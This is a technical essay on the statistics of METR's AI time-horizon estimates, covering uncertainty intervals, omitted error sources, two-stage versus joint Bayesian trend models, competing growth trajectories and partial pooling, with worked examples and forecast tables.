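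The correlation of 0.38 between agents' excess success rates is a rough guide to the real value. At that correlation, the factor falls only from 2.7 to 2.2. This is consistent with the January note's description of the errors in relative comparisons as only "a bit smaller". The errors are probably more correlated for agents of similar strength than for the average pair, because the same tasks determine both horizons.

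Even with pairing, a small lead is weak evidence of a real difference between models. Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.0 was 1.8 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but that difference would not be clear at a correlation of 0.38. The January note says it makes little sense to care whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### What the intervals leave out

Each draw reuses the same human times, scoring and kind of curve, so the intervals don't include error from any of these. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which made the intervals 14% wider. The increase is small because independent errors on many tasks largely average out. ErnestScribbler found that an error shifting all tasks in the same direction, if it were as large as the typical difference between people, would move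 horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The table puts these results beside the estimates from earlier sections, for comparison with the usual factor of two:

| Left out of the interval | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Random error in human times | 36% shorter for Opus 4.6 after correction (0% to 60% is possible) |
| Systematic error in human times | Up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |
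| Failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer if included |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent agents |
| Success threshold | About twice as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with continuous scores |
| A different kind of work | 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use |

Correcting for random error in the human times mostly shortens recent agents' horizons, as does choosing another curve, so a wider interval around the same estimate wouldn't account for these shifts. For Opus 4.6, the best estimate of each effect is smaller than a factor of two.

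A systematic error in the human times is about as large as the interval. Treating the factor of 2.3 as a second, independent 95% range gives a combined range of about a factor of three each way. This is less than the product of the two factors, 4.6, because both errors are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. If the error is the same for tasks of every length, it doesn't affect the comparison between E and F.

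Time horizons differ between kinds of work by far more than the width of the bootstrap intervals. More tasks like METR's would narrow the interval for Opus 4.6, but they would not measure its horizon for operating a desktop program from screenshots.

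## Estimating the trend in two stages or in one joint model

A single agent's horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but most people look at METR's plot for its trend. METR estimates the trend in two stages. It fits each agent's success curve to get a horizon, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

$$\log h_j = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 d_j + e_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the date the developer announced the AI system, and $e_j$ is the agent's distance from the line. METR chooses $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of $\log 2/\gamma_1$.

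For leading agents from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizons gave almost the same result, 204 days. In January 2026 METR published these doubling times for its two data releases:

| Agents released | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
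| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so the 196-day figure in the last column uses those models' old horizons. All these figures predate the March correction. The old penalty made strong agents' horizons too long and weak agents' too short, so the corrected doubling times should be slightly longer.

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times. Steady exponential growth would give about the same doubling time from any starting date, so either growth has sped up or the shorter periods contain too few agents to tell. TH1.1 had only 11 leading agents in January. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues still shows exponential growth in some capabilities.

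Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Both fit poorly, while the exponential had an R² of at least 0.96. They didn't try curves with more parameters because 12 agents would be too few to estimate them. On its page of current estimates, METR gives a related reason for not fitting a curve that levels off. Such a curve looks exponential at first, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

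### Errors that cancel

The least-squares slope is

$$\hat\gamma_1 = \frac{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)\,\log \hat h_j}{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average release date and $\hat h_j$ the estimated horizon. Suppose METR's tasks happen to be easy for agents, which doubles every horizon. Each $\log\hat h_j$ then rises by $\log 2$, and the numerator rises by $\log 2$ times the sum of $d_j-\bar d$. That sum is always zero, so the line moves up but its slope stays the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon.

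When errors in the log horizons are partly shared, the shared part cancels in the slope. If all the errors have the same size and every pair has correlation $r$, the standard error of the slope is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times what it would be with uncorrelated errors. A correlation of 0.38 reduces it by about a fifth, and a correlation of 0.8 by more than half. METR's bootstrap uses separate draws for each agent, which leaves out this correlation, so it would give an interval for the slope that is too wide.

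Forecasts also depend much more on the slope than on the level. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would then take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

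### Errors that change the slope

The cancellation fails if the error depends on the release date. Take four invented agents, released a year apart, whose horizons double every six months. In the last column, the tasks are too easy only for the two newest agents:

| Release | True horizon | All doubled | Newest two doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 4 min | 8 min | 4 min |
| Year 1 | 16 min | 32 min | 16 min |
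| Year 2 | 64 min | 128 min | 128 min |
| Year 3 | 256 min | 512 min | 512 min |
| Fitted doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months |

This can happen because different tasks determine the horizons of old and new agents. A GPT-4 agent's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's mostly on tasks of several hours. If METR's long tasks happen to be easy for their length but its short tasks aren't, only recent agents get longer horizons as a result.

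The move from TH1.0 to TH1.1 had an effect of this kind. It lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, or about a quarter faster growth. The new figure is just inside the old interval, but METR points out that the interval covers the range of results expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two releases share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

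Several of the errors described in earlier sections also depend on the agent's release date. Random noise in the human times and the shape of the logistic curve both seem to lengthen the newest agents' 50% horizons most, which would make the trend look steeper than it is.

Changes to how the horizons are estimated seem to have little effect on the doubling time. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaced METR's logistic curve with isotonic regression, and the doubling time changed only from 121 to 130 days. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

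ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled baseliners, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks. The fit then underestimates recent agents' time horizons, and true growth is faster than the plot shows.

### What the regression leaves out

METR first reduces each agent's runs to a single number, its time horizon, and then fits the trend line to those numbers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this method loses information between stages, and suggest that fitting both stages together could use the data better.

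Ordinary least squares gives all these estimates equal weight, although some are much more precise than others. GPT-2's horizon is estimated from SWAA alone, and GPT-2 is also at the far end of the line, where a single point most affects the slope. The usual remedy is weighted least squares, which gives precise estimates more weight. Kwa and colleagues found that it made little difference to the trend. In METR's January note, Kwa adds that the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

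The regression also depends on which agents count as leading. METR had horizons for 33 agents in TH1.0 but classed only 17 as state of the art. If an agent qualifies by having the longest estimated horizon so far, agents whose horizons are overestimated are more likely to qualify. If two equally good agents have independent errors, with the usual intervals of a factor of two each way, the one with the longer estimate will be overestimated by about 22% on average. With five such agents, the average overestimate for the top one rises to about 50%. Because developers now release more agents than they did in 2019, this bias could make the trend slightly too steep.

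### One model for tasks, agents and dates

A joint model puts both stages into one set of equations. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's post from February 2026, builds one from the two-parameter model, with a slope $a_i$ and difficulty $b_i$ for each task and an ability $\theta_j$ for each agent. The difficulty depends on human time but can depart from it:

$$b_i = c_0 + c_1\log t_i + u_i$$

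The residual difficulty $u_i$ has a normal distribution with mean zero, and the model estimates its spread. Ability depends on release date in much the same way:

$$\theta_j = g(d_j) + v_j$$

The function $g$ is the trend, and $v_j$ is the agent's deviation from it, again normal with mean zero. The model includes these deviations because two agents released on the same day may not be equally capable.

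An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which a task of average difficulty for its length matches the agent's ability, so

$$\log h_j = \frac{\theta_j - c_0}{c_1}$$

If $g$ is a straight line with slope $\gamma_1$, the horizon doubles every $c_1\log 2/\gamma_1$.

Moss uses Bayesian methods to estimate the difficulties, slopes, abilities and trend together. The software produces thousands of sets of values for all of them, and sets that explain the results better appear more often. Each set implies a doubling time, and the middle 95% of these doubling times form a credible interval.

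The joint model accounts for most of what the regression leaves out. An agent whose ability is uncertain given its results has a wide range of plausible values of $\theta_j$, so it has little influence on the trend. If every agent does badly on some task, the model can attribute this to the task instead of lowering every agent's estimated ability. Agents behind the leaders can stay in the data because $v_j$ can be negative, but $g$ then describes the average agent in the data rather than the best one.

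The joint model doesn't correct for unrepresentative tasks. If METR's long tasks are easier for agents than long tasks in general, the model will misestimate the relationship between human time and difficulty, and its trend will be too steep as well.

With a straight line for $g$, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months (about 113 to 155 days). METR's two-stage estimate from nearly the same data was also 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. Moss's much more elaborate model therefore barely changed the estimate of the average growth rate since 2023.

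### Four trajectories

The joint model makes it easy to replace the straight line with another curve. Moss tried four:

- A linear trend in ability, which means exponential growth in the horizon.
- A quadratic trend, in which growth keeps speeding up.
- A power law, which can speed up or slow down.
- A saturating curve, which levels off.

All four trends fit the TH1.1 data about equally well. Moss compared them by expected log predictive density, the sum of the log probabilities that a model gives to results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points. The power law's estimated exponent was on the accelerating side, so under that model the data don't support slower-than-exponential growth. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data didn't constrain that date.

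The forecasts differ much more than the fits. The table gives the average predicted date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% credible intervals:

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |

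The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. Moss chose 125 years because of its role in the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding. According to METR's January note, changing only the parameter for how much growth speeds up can move that model's forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

Moss's one-month dates aren't directly comparable with METR's, because Moss seems to use a calendar month of about 730 hours rather than a working month of 167. September 2028 is about 7.7 doublings after December 2025, the date of GPT-5.2, the last agent in Moss's data. With a 167-hour month, the trend in December 2025 would be only 49 minutes, far below METR's estimates of several hours for the best agents. Converting to working months would make the linear date about nine months earlier.

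The near-equal scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. Leave-one-out scoring removes one result at a time, so the model still estimates the agent's ability from its results on all the other tasks. The shape of $g$ therefore hardly affects the prediction, and even a badly wrong trend could score well. Leaving out the newest agents entirely and predicting their results from their release dates would be more informative. METR has added five agents since GPT-5.2, enough for a small test of this kind, but the strongest of them are close to the limit of what the suite can measure.

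The data may favour one trajectory over another by more than Moss's scores suggest, but they can't favour it by much, because the curves are nearly the same over the period with data and separate only later.

### Older agents and a bend in 2024

Thomas Kwa objected that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of Moss's curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend. He expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period.

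Moss then refitted all four curves to TH1.0 and TH1.1 together. The scores became even closer, within about 3 points, but the agents before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss thought leaving out the early agents was acceptable and probably preferable. That is reasonable for forecasting the next few years, but it removes the evidence that could best distinguish steady from accelerating growth.

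Combining the releases is less of a problem in a joint model than in a plot of horizons, because tasks that appear in both releases put all the agents on one scale, just as shared questions link two exams. The 53 tasks that METR revised may have changed in difficulty, so they can't safely serve as links.

In a later comment on Moss's post, Korenblit, a data science student, extended the model to allow a sudden bend in the trend. The estimated bend was in early 2024, and the trend was more than seven times as steep afterward. Korenblit compared the bent and straight lines by Bayesian stacking, which finds the mixture of models that best predicts left-out results. The bent line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win" because the two fit almost equally well.

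Korenblit's version also treats the human times as uncertain. Moss hadn't known that the individual baseline times were in METR's public repository. These times include more extreme values than expected under a log-normal distribution, and a Student t distribution for the log times fits them much better. Assuming larger errors in the expert estimates changed the results little.

### Pulling agents towards the trend

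In a joint model, an agent's estimated ability depends partly on when its developer released it. Statisticians call this partial pooling. To see how it works, suppose that an agent's own runs give an estimate $\log\hat h_j$ with standard error $s_j$, that the trend predicts $\log h^{\text{trend}}_j$, and that agents typically deviate from the trend by $\omega$. If all the errors are normal, the pooled estimate is

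$$w_j\log\hat h_j + (1-w_j)\log h^{\text{trend}}_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+s_j^2}$$

The less precise the agent's own estimate, the more the trend counts.

Suppose $\omega$ is 0.35, so agents typically deviate from the trend by a factor of 1.4. Suppose also that the estimate from one agent's runs alone is a horizon of 12 hours, while the trend predicts 6. If the agent's own interval extends a factor of two each way, $s_j$ is also about 0.35, and the pooled estimate is about 8 hours 30 minutes. If the interval is as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's, $s_j$ is about 0.64, and the pooled estimate is about 7 hours.

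Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average if the trend is right. An agent that appears far above the trend has probably been lucky, and pooling corrects for that. But it also makes each horizon depend partly on the agent's release date. If the developer had released the same agent a year earlier, a trend with a 4.3-month doubling time would have predicted 52 minutes instead of 6 hours. The pooled estimate with the wide interval would then be about 1 hour 35 minutes instead of 7 hours, from the same runs.

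For the same reason, a plot of pooled horizons from a joint model against release date is not evidence for the trend. Pooling moved the agent described above from a full doubling above the line to less than a quarter of a doubling above it. If growth had just sped up, the newest agents would all be above the old trend, and pooling would hide much of the difference. A regression on the pooled values would show too little scatter and give too narrow an interval for the slope. A test of the trend has to compare different curves inside the joint model or use horizons estimated without release dates.

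Nguyen and Fithian provide horizons of the second kind. Their Model 2 estimates task difficulties and agents' abilities together, but each ability is a free parameter, with no assumed trend over time. They use release dates only for plotting, so the model can't have imposed the exponential growth in their plot. Their horizons are therefore suitable for a separate regression, since they benefit from the better treatment of difficulty without being pulled towards a trend line.

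If difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, as their results suggest, ability and log horizon can't both follow a linear trend, so anyone fitting a joint model has to choose which one does. Moss's model doesn't require this choice because it assumes that difficulty rises linearly with log human time. If ability rose steadily, horizons would grow faster in the flat range. For example, if difficulty rose a third as fast there as elsewhere, a horizon that normally doubles every 131 days would double every 44 days until it reached half an hour, and then slow down again.

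### Choosing between the two methods

The two-stage method is enough to estimate the average growth rate over several years. The horizons span many doublings, so errors of a factor of two have little effect on the estimate. The joint model's doubling time also agrees with METR's.

The two-stage method can also account for correlated errors without a joint model. In each bootstrap draw, the analyst would use the same sample of tasks for all agents, refit every horizon and then refit the line. The spread of the slopes reflects the horizons' unequal precision and their shared errors. Resampling the agents as well would account for their small number, which Kwa and colleagues treated as a separate source of uncertainty in their forecasts.

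A two-stage fit isn't enough to establish whether growth sped up in 2024 or is still speeding up. That depends on a few recent agents, whose horizon estimates have large, lopsided errors that are probably related to their release dates. A joint model can properly represent the size and lopsidedness of these errors, but it still needs representative tasks and accurate human times for long tasks. For forecasts many doublings ahead, it mainly shows how much the forecast depends on the chosen curve.

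The two-stage method also has trouble with agents that pass nearly all the tasks. The regression requires a horizon estimate for each agent, but METR has no reliable one for Claude Mythos Preview. Leaving out such agents would bias the trend downwards, because they are the strongest. A joint model can use their runs as evidence that their ability is above some level. It would also estimate a horizon for each of them, but that estimate would come mostly from the assumed trend, because the runs provide so little information.
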